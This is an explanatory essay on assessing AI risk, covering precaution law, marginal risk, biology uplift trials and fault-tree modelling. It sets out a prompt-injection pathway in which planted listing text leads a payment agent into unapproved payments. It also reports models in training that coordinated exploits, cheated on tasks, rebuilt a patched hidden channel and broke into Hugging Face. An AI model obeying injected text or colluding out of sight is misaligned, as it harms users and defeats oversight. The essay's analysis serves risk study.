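The normalcy account also supports a common way of reasoning. Someone worried about being late for work may reason that the car is unlikely to break down and a traffic jam is unlikely too, so the risk of being late is low. This inference is valid on the normalcy account, because the risk that at least one of two things happens equals the higher of their individual risks. The inference can fail if risk is measured by probability. The chance of rolling a five is one in six, as is the chance of rolling a six, but the chance of rolling one or the other is one in three.

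Regulators rely on similar reasoning when they disregard every risk below a set floor, a practice called *de minimis* risk management. The US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to adopt it explicitly, in the 1960s. Suppose a bank identifies 200 independent ways to defraud its payment agent, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and dismisses them all because its floor is 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one of them happens in a given year is about 2%, so the bank should expect a fraud about once every fifty years, even though it has reasoned correctly on the normalcy account. Ebert and colleagues accept that such practices may need reform.

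They also give a counterexample to their own account. Bomb 3 explodes if six specific numbers between 1 and 99 come up, at odds of more than a billion to one, so it is about 80 times less likely to explode than Bomb 1. But the two bombs are equally risky on both the modal and the normalcy accounts, because in each case six balls merely have to fall a certain way. They conclude that normalcy can't fill every role a notion of risk has to fill, and they favour keeping both probability and normalcy as legitimate ways of making the everyday idea of risk precise.

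*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues against using either alternative to make decisions. When two harms are equally likely and equally bad but one is stranger, both alternatives rank the stranger harm as the smaller risk. They could still rank it lower if it were slightly worse, so someone who followed the ranking would bring about worse results over time.

*A unified theory of risk* (Hirvelä and Paterson, 2024) criticises both alternatives and proposes a new account, partly on the ground that risks add up. *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (Smith, 2026) replies that a reinterpreted normalcy account can partly avoid these criticisms.

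Probability is the better measure for decisions about harm whenever someone can estimate it, because losses add up. The rival accounts are more useful for finding ways harm could happen. An assessor can ask how little would have to change for a harm to happen, and whether the harm would need a special explanation. Both answers are worrying for an agent that tends to obey prompt injections. A stranger only has to write a sentence where the agent will read it, and the harm would need no special explanation because the agent would be behaving as it usually does.

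### What the Pfizer judgment requires

In 2002 EU judges had to decide how much evidence of a possible harm public authorities need before they may act on it. Farmers had long fed their animals low doses of antibiotics to speed up growth, and doctors used some of the same drugs, or related ones, to treat people. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced.

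The fear was that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drug, that the resistance would pass to people, for instance through food, and that doctors would then be unable to cure some dangerous infections. When the Council acted, nobody had proved the link between the additives and resistance in people.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark had already banned virginiamycin but acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because its doctors were not yet using that class of antibiotic. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as new evidence that resistance could be transferred. The committee replied that the study contained nothing new, but the Council still banned virginiamycin.

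Pfizer sued to annul an EU ban on antibiotic additives, but in case T-13/99 the Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, dismissed the claim. The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), sets out the conditions for precaution. Authorities can act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on "mere conjecture" that hasn't been verified scientifically. The risk must be real, with some probability of harm. Authorities also can't set the acceptable level of risk at zero.

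Before acting, authorities must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. How much risk society should accept is a political decision. Authorities may depart from their experts' advice, but Segnana explains that they must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

Pfizer disputed the last step of the pathway, arguing that Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace any that stopped working, and that the resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems. The judges answered that resistance had appeared worldwide and was virtually irreversible, that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim. The EU institutions relied on three studies to link the additives to resistance in people, and none of the studies was definitive.

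In a companion case about another of the drugs, bacitracin zinc, the institutions had not even asked the committee for an opinion. The court accepted evidence about other antibiotics of the same class. Similarly, a regulator might support a step in a pathway with evidence from a similar AI agent, if the two are alike in the relevant respect.

The court defined risk in terms of probability but required no figure. It examined the evidence for each step, so its test is close to the credible-pathway standard, except that it also required the evidence to be scientific. The judges left the institutions wide discretion and looked only for manifest errors. Their ruling establishes only that the Council could lawfully ban virginiamycin on this evidence, not that the danger was real or the ban wise. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, which also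 covers later cases, argues that the Court has followed an approach based on quantitative thresholds in challenges to regulatory acts. It concludes that this approach is legally tenable but does not do justice to the precautionary principle.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" and "plausibly"

AI rules express the same idea in different words, also without numbers. The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Its definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, and California's definition of catastrophic risk requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". The OECD's definition of an AI hazard instead covers events that could "plausibly" lead to harm.

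"Plausibly" means that events could really lead from the hazard to the harm, while "reasonably foreseeable" describes what a sensible person in the developer's position could have anticipated. If a researcher discovers a new way to hijack payment agents, a loss is plausible from that day, but a developer who released an agent the year before may not have been able to foresee it. Conversely, any developer can foresee that some customers will ask an agent to pay a bill without checking the amount, but if the bank has given the agent no power to pay, a loss through an automatic payment is not plausible.

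A duty to prevent foreseeable harm suits judgments about blame. Plausibility is the better standard for monitoring a product already in use, because it accounts for what people have learnt since its release.

### Very severe harms with very small probabilities

Severity makes the question harder. Many people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20 but not the same chance of a catastrophe. Pushed further, that thought becomes an argument for acting on very small probabilities:

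1. The weight of a possible harm is its probability multiplied by its severity.
2. Some harms would be so severe that this product is large even if the probability is tiny.
3. For some AI systems, nobody can show that the probability of such a harm is any lower than that.
4. Some precaution would reduce the probability by enough to be worth its cost.
5. Therefore someone should take that precaution.

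If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a yearly probability of one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the probability would be worth up to $5 million a year. This calculation is sound if the one-in-a-million figure comes from evidence, and engineers and insurers routinely act on small probabilities.

The problem is premise 3, which almost anything satisfies. Nobody can prove that a grocery agent has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the collapse of civilisation, and anyone can strengthen the case by describing a worse collapse. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If the promised reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny chance that the stranger will deliver favours handing over the wallet. The same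 reasoning also counts against banning the grocery agent, since the ban might cause the collapse by some equally unknown route.

One reply is to require evidence, as the Pfizer court did. Being unable to show that a probability is below one in a million is not a reason to think it is that high. Where nobody has evidence for a conjecture or for its opposite, neither gives a reason to act. This excludes the mugger and the grocery agent. Sienicki and Sienicki's rule that each step needs its own evidence also stops people from claiming a more severe harm without more evidence, because a worse outcome usually takes more steps. But evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked for it, which is common with new technology. In that case the sensible precaution is often to run a test, which is usually far less burdensome than a ban.

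Another reply is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below a floor. This also answers the mugger, but it brings back the problem of the bank with 200 small frauds, because anyone can get a large risk under the floor by dividing it into enough scenarios. According to *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, Smith has proposed using normalcy to decide which possibilities to ignore and probability to assess the rest. A normalcy floor does not depend on how finely someone divides the scenarios, but 200 abnormal frauds can still add up to a likely loss.

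Others reject premise 1. Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing probability and consequence to a single product, and some harms may not be measurable on the same scale as money. In a related dispute, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so can't be used to choose between actions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* replies that this proof depends on comparisons that people may be unable to make when the outcomes have no common measure. If this reply succeeds, the principle may be coherent, but that alone would not establish which conceivable harms to guard against.

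A European Environment Agency review examined 88 alleged cases of governments regulating as a precaution against a danger that didn't exist. It confirmed only four: US swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. Most of the others were real risks, unresolved questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or trade-offs between risks. This counts against the claim that precaution is usually needless. It is weaker evidence about the argument from severity, because governments seldom regulate on bare conjecture, so the review can't show what would happen if they did.

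A severe harm can justify action at a lower probability than a mild one would. Irreversibility can lower that probability further, as it did for the Pfizer judges. Even for a severe harm, there must be evidence that a pathway to it exists.

### A test for realistic possibilities

An assessor can apply the credible-pathway standard by asking five questions. They overlap with the CSIS guide's list of things to measure, which also includes what the person causing the harm already has and which barriers remain.

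1. Who or what starts the harm? Name a person with a motive and some means, or a specific failure.
2. What are the steps from there to the harm, including each safeguard that has to fail?
3. Who suffers the harm, and how badly?
4. What evidence is there for each step?
5. What would show that the pathway is closed?

Suppose a fraudster wants to drain a household's card by planting instructions in a product listing. The household can lose at most the card's limit.

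| Step | Evidence that it can happen | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster plants the text | The shop lets sellers write their own listings | The agent can open only listings that someone has vetted |
| The agent reads it and obeys | Skilled testers succeed with similar text | Nothing conclusive, though repeated failures by skilled testers make it less likely |
| The payment goes through without approval | Operator's confirmation step failed when it bought Fowler's eggs | The bank refuses any payment that the customer has not approved on a separate device |
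| The household can't get its money back | The card's terms exclude payments made by agents | The bank guarantees a refund, though the bank then bears the loss |

If evidence supports every step of the pathway to harm, the possibility is realistic, and the household or the bank can then ask how likely the harm is and what a safeguard would cost. If one step has no evidence either way, it is the next one to investigate, more urgently if the harm would be severe. Repeated losses that nobody can explain are reason enough to act while the search for the pathway continues.

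Blocking an essential step closes one pathway, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an assessor must also check for others. For example, according to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI found weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face that models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on their tasks. The company patched the flaws it had found and resumed training. Within days, the agents had rebuilt the channel, and they later used it during the break-in.

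## Marginal risk and the evidence from biology trials

A realistic pathway to harm may exist whether or not anyone uses AI. Card fraud existed long before payment agents, so a bank that wants to know how much risk an agent adds has to compare the risk with and without it. Suppose a household has a 4 in 1,000 chance of losing $500 to card fraud in a year without an agent, and a 5 in 1,000 chance with one. The baseline is the risk that would exist without the AI system, here 4 in 1,000. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to the baseline, here 1 in 1,000. Marginal risk can be negative, for instance if the agent is better than its owner at spotting fake shops.

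Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already had. It is easier to measure than marginal risk, because an experimenter can give AI to one group and only the internet to another. But a large uplift may add little risk. For example, if a model lets a fraudster write forty convincing product listings a day instead of ten, the uplift is fourfold, but the marginal risk is zero if the shop's filters catch all forty.

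### Six steps and a choice of baseline

The idea became prominent in the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't take them back or see what people do with them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing any way of misusing such a model:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
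2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, including by using AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The six may still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open models increased it. Skipping steps also helps explain why experts talked past one another. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, which sounds alarming to anyone who starts at step 4 without first learning in step 2 that the same information is on the internet.

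Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without Photoshop skills make them of anyone they chose. The judgment about software flaws, made in February 2024, assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. More than two years later, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw.

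The result also depends on which baseline the assessor picks. One can compare an open release with a world without the model, or with a release of the same model behind the developer's filters. The second comparison can mislead because, if the filters are poor, the restricted version is already dangerous and publishing the weights seems to add little risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps also don't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

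The US government's guidance takes the same approach. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, the American standards agency. The guidelines are mainly for developers of large general-purpose models that people could put to dangerous use. One purpose of the revision was to stress marginal risk, according to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

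Under the guidelines, before training a model, a developer lists who might misuse it, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, and which of those tasks the model could help with. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, taking into account these people's existing tools, numbers and goals, as well as physical barriers such as controls on materials. After training, the developer first runs cheap tests that might show the model lacks the ability to help, then more expensive ones if the first tests don't rule it out. Finally, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk.

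The institute also suggests a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model actually poses afterward, because people keep finding new ways to misuse released models. The margin should be wider for risks that are more severe or less certain.

### Distance to harm

The same model can add very different amounts of risk depending on who uses it. CSIS pictures a harmful outcome as a gate at the top of a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The rungs are what a person or organisation needs to reach the gate, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff. Everyone starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others.

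Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model can supply three, all of them know-how. A novice who already met two of the others now meets five, but still has no laboratory. An expert who already met the other seven gains the same three and can now complete the project, which was impossible before. A state that already met all ten gains speed at most.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a barrier that most people can't get past, because a model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone but can't supply the uranium or centrifuges. CSIS cites research suggesting that AI could still help states that already have scientists, industry and civilian reactors with tasks such as design and procurement.

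The evidence from biology is more mixed. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The AI added something new, but the work also took expert staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory testing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also warns that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" for experts, who can try far more designs than before.

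People with skills between those of novices and experts may matter most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. But there are many more novices than experts, and 100,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of success together pose as much risk as ten people who each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. An assessor therefore needs to know how many people at each skill level would try, which an uplift experiment can't measure.

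### Two studies from February 2026

Two studies of novices appeared in the same month and seem to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at computers, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory.

| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
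|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices, in cohorts of 10 and 47 | 153 novices |
| Tasks | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Five practical tasks over eight weeks |
| Comparison | AI and internet, or internet alone | AI and internet, or internet alone |
| Main result with AI | Over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core workflow |
| Main result without AI | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core workflow |
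| Estimated effect of AI | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |

In the computer study, ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions for two months, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Novices' accuracy rose from roughly 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

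Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight problem sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts without AI. They beat the experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that the novices had become as good as experts.

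On the remaining set, novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, which Zhang and colleagues treat as no difference. Everyone had received a key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would otherwise have helped. If they are right, providing the paper improved the baseline and eliminated nearly all of the uplift from AI.

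The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. On one set, the best model got 60.5% by itself, while novices with AI got 42.2%. Safeguards seem to have made little difference, as 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

The laboratory trial was larger and more tightly controlled. The research group Active Site ran it, registered the main measure in advance, and randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and three of them formed the core workflow. The AI group could use the leading models from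 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core workflow. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The secondary results, however, tend to favor the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, narrowly missing statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This second comparison is less trustworthy because it leaves out people who dropped out, and AI may have affected who stayed. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues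 tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore moderately reduce the chance of success, leave it unchanged, or more than double it. For the core workflow, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

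### Reading the two results together

The laboratory trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core workflow. Only nine participants finished it across both groups, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

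Improvement at a single task is also hard to detect from how many people complete a long chain of tasks. In the full groups, success at growing cells was about 1.25 times as common with AI. If AI had helped with nothing else, and success at each task were independent, completion of the core workflow would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%. That is roughly one extra person out of 77, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size.

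Even so, the gap between the studies is probably not just noise. Accuracy on the computer tasks rose about 3.5-fold, which is above the top of the trial's range for a typical laboratory task. Older models can't explain the gap, because both studies offered many of the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The UK AI Security Institute also found, according to CSIS, that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a related task, compared with people who had only the internet. That result fits the pattern, because writing a plan is much closer to what a language model does than carrying one out.

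Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see how things are done. The AI group also became less convinced during the study that the models were helping. Skill with AI may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing language models, whereas Hong and colleagues gave theirs four hours of training. In Hong and colleagues' study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

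Neither study measured the risk of an attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police or intend to hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is evidence about a few steps in one pathway, for one kind of person, with mid-2025 models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Respondents also thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If a quarter of the existing risk came from people whom AI would help in this way, and their part of the risk grew fivefold, the total would double, since 0.75 + 5 ×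 0.25 = 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but the example shows why we can't treat an uplift figure as a multiplier of risk.

### The evidence since then

Tests of AI working alone have moved faster than trials with people. In June, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on three digital biology tasks, though the agents did less well where a task needed novel reasoning. This is evidence of capability, but it doesn't measure how much further a person would get with an agent's help.

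Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains why scores on biology benchmarks have become less useful. A model with a low score probably adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the benchmarks may not predict what happens in practice. Developers could use the tests to rule out danger when models scored below experts, but most frontier models now score too high for that.

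More trials would help, but they are slow. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in an article for METR (2026) that a team of four spent more than a year on the project, which cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model.

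Under that schedule, people may use a dangerous model for months before a trial detects the problem. Righetti considers this tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. A developer that has published a model's weights can't tighten its safeguards. Righetti also wants trials with teams of experts, though experts are harder to recruit and their success at new research is harder to define.

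In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the two February studies to compare digital and laboratory uplift, and it described the laboratory evidence as mixed. Refusal rates can't replace such trials, because they are evidence of a model's propensity to help with harmful requests rather than of the uplift it provides. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure offers limited reassurance for an open model, because users can train the refusals away.

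Testing systems one at a time may also miss the risks of combining them, because each could seem acceptable alone. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial, warns that general AI agents and specialised biological tools may pose greater risks together than either does alone.

The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal with written and computer-based biology but probably only a little in the laboratory. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, and the laboratory trial puts no upper limit on how much they help. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio expects dangerous uplift to emerge along a spectrum rather than at a clear line. If so, no single trial is likely to show when uplift becomes dangerous, which complicates company policies that depend on a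 model crossing a capability threshold.

### When the baseline keeps rising

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that many small increases can each seem acceptable while the total becomes dangerous. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and each new model raises it by 10% over the previous level. A rule that blocks only models adding more than 10% would allow them all. After ten releases the risk would be 2.6 times its starting level, and after twenty it would be 6.7 times, or about 1 in 1,500.

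The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines allow this comparison, since they direct developers to count "existing models" among the tools that people already have. Comparing a new model with a rival's existing one is a fair way to measure what the new model adds when the rival's is already available, but it can't show how much the two have added together compared with having neither.

Small additions to risk are the hardest to detect in experiments, which makes the problem worse. A trial that would probably miss a doubling of the odds has almost no chance of detecting a 10% increase. Twenty developers could each run an honest trial, find no significant effect, and release their models.

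The rule also favors developers who release second. A cautious developer might hold back a model that would add a lot of risk, then release it once a rival has put out something similar, because the marginal risk would then be close to zero. The developer would be right that holding back no longer protected anyone, but every developer after the first could make the same argument, and nobody would be responsible for the total risk.

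A defender of marginal risk can reply that a single developer still needs to know what difference its release would make. Blocking a model that adds no risk prevents no harm and loses whatever good the model would do. The baseline can also fall, as when companies withdraw models or defences improve. The objection does show that somebody must track total risk as well. A developer can measure what its model adds to today's tools, while a regulator, or developers acting together, compares today's risk with the risk at a fixed earlier point and with the level society is willing to accept.

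The guidelines partly address this by telling developers to revise their estimates when the wider world becomes more or less vulnerable, and to assess the residual risk of a release. But they are written mainly for individual developers, and no single developer is well placed to add up the effects of everyone's models.

One remedy would be to run the same uplift trial repeatedly with three groups: one with the internet alone, one with last year's models and one with the newest. Comparing the newest-model group with the internet-only group would show how much AI helps novices in total, and comparing it with the group using last year's models would show how much the latest models added. The extra group might not cost much. Righetti reports that most of the laboratory trial's costs were fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

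However, an internet-only control group is becoming artificial. Both February studies had to keep AI summaries out of their control groups' search results, and four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group admitted occasionally using AI anyway. Such a group no longer represents how people work, but researchers still need it as a fixed baseline for measuring the total change.

Total risk is also harder to estimate than a difference between two groups, particularly for attacks that have rarely or never happened. If the total is too high, blocking the newest model may barely reduce it. Strengthening a barrier that every attacker has to get past, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, could reduce it more. CSIS notes that an update to the American framework for this screening was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

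## Estimating the path from capability to harm

A regulator deciding which barrier to strengthen needs to know what stands between a model's abilities and the damage somebody could do with them. Analysts try to estimate this through risk modelling. They set out a risk pathway from a hazard to a harm, as in the test for realistic possibilities, then estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would follow.

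In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the findings of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Like Murray and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. A model that writes excellent malicious software causes harm only when someone with a motive uses that software on a target whose defences fail.

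### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem, since they had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the accident is that an intruder gets into a small company's network, either with a stolen password (a 10% chance each year) or through a flaw in the company's website (a 5% chance). Either is enough, so the diagram joins them with an OR. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. When an accident needs several causes at once, the diagram joins them with an AND, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

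An event tree starts from an event and works forwards to its possible outcomes. Once the intruder is in, there might be a 60% chance that staff notice in time. If they don't, there might be a 75% chance that the company can restore its files from backups. That leaves a 40% × 25% = 10% chance that the break-in ends in a severe loss. Combining the two trees gives a yearly chance of severe loss of 14.5% × 10%, or about 1.5%.

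Both diagrams depend on the analyst being able to list the ways a system fails. This is reasonable for pumps and valves, but language models do open-ended work and can fail in ways that aren't visible in their output. Intruders, unlike mechanical faults, also change their methods when a defence works.

### Three factors and broad bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt the reactor methods to AI. Their assessors trace pathways in both directions, forwards from what a system can do and backwards from a harm to whatever would have made it possible. To show how to combine the steps, they give a simplified formula:

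P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model can write malicious software that gets past common antivirus programs. If it can, there is a 50% chance that someone uses it for this within a year, and if someone does, there is a 10% chance of serious harm. The probability of serious harm from this use is then 4%. If a test proves that the model has the ability, the probability rises only to 5%. The other two factors depend on people and defences, and no test of the model measures them.

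A test that finds no ability can change the estimate much more. If skilled testers fail so thoroughly that the chance that the system has the ability falls to 1%, the scenario that depends on it can't be more likely than 1%. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to justify a low estimate with this kind of argument from inability.

The formula has two gaps. It was written for misuse, so it doesn't fit accidents such as Fowler's egg order. The wider framework covers accidents, because assessors must consider harm from a system's incompetence as well as its competence. The formula also has a single term for misuse, which doesn't distinguish one attempt a year from 10,000. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to account for how often opportunities arise and for any dependence between the steps.

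Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, each covering a wide range, rather than produce a figure as exact as 4%. The top level runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues accept the loss of detail because they want to cover many kinds of risk, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

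Broad bands avoid false precision, but they can hide real changes. If a new model raised the probability of some harm from 15% to 27%, the likelihood level would stay the same. The summary can also understate the total risk, because it reports only the highest risk level among the scenarios. The bank with 200 small frauds would get the same headline result as a bank with one. The framework's full log lists every scenario, so a reader could still add up the risks.

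### Five steps and a bottleneck

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI estimate each step of a pathway separately. If an attack succeeds only when every step succeeds, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have worked.

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). A new AI model then raises the chance of success for one step to 90%, perhaps by writing much better malicious software. The attack now succeeds 5.6% of the time, or 1.8 times as often. Now suppose one of the other steps had only a 1% chance of success all along, because nearly every target has a defence that works.

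| | Other four steps at 50% | One of the other four at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| Chance of success with AI | 5.6% | 0.11% |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 25 | 0.5 |

The ratio is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand column AI adds one success in every 2,000 attempts. A report that AI makes an attack "1.8 times as likely to succeed" could describe either case. The difficult step is a bottleneck, so help with it would matter far more than help with any other step. A model that raised the chance of completing that step from 1% to 50% would make the attack 50 times as likely to succeed.

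Small improvements to many steps can also make an attack more likely to succeed than a large improvement to one. If a model raised the chance of success at all five steps from 50% to 60%, the attack would succeed 7.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% if it raised only one step to 90%. A developer who looks only for large gains on one task could miss the combined effect of these smaller gains.

### SaferAI's four factors and six steps

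The chance that an attempt succeeds is only one of the four factors in SaferAI's model of deliberate misuse. The others are the number of people or groups who attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, and the damage each success does. Multiplying all four gives the expected yearly harm. In this invented example, the five-step attack is a form of extortion:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
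|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 200 | 250 | 1.25 times |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.8 times |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.1 times |
| Expected yearly damage | $6.25 million | $18.6 million | 2.97 times |

Although no factor doubles, the expected damage almost triples. With the 1% bottleneck, it would also almost triple, but only from $125,000 to about $371,000.

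To fill in a table like this with real estimates, Murray and colleagues follow six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The lists they started from allowed 560 combinations, which they cut down using historical records and expert advice.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into the steps of the attack.
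3. Estimate each factor's baseline, with no real help from AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do. In practice these are benchmarks, because they are cheap and work on any model.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as models do better on those indicators.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total harm, with a range around it.

Step 5 uses measurements of ability to estimate risk. Researchers show an expert a benchmark task and ask how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to succeed at a particular step of an attack if that task were the hardest the model could reliably do. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and revise them privately. Researchers repeat the question for about five tasks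 of increasing difficulty to produce a curve relating benchmark score to probability of success, which analysts can use to make estimates for models that don't exist yet.

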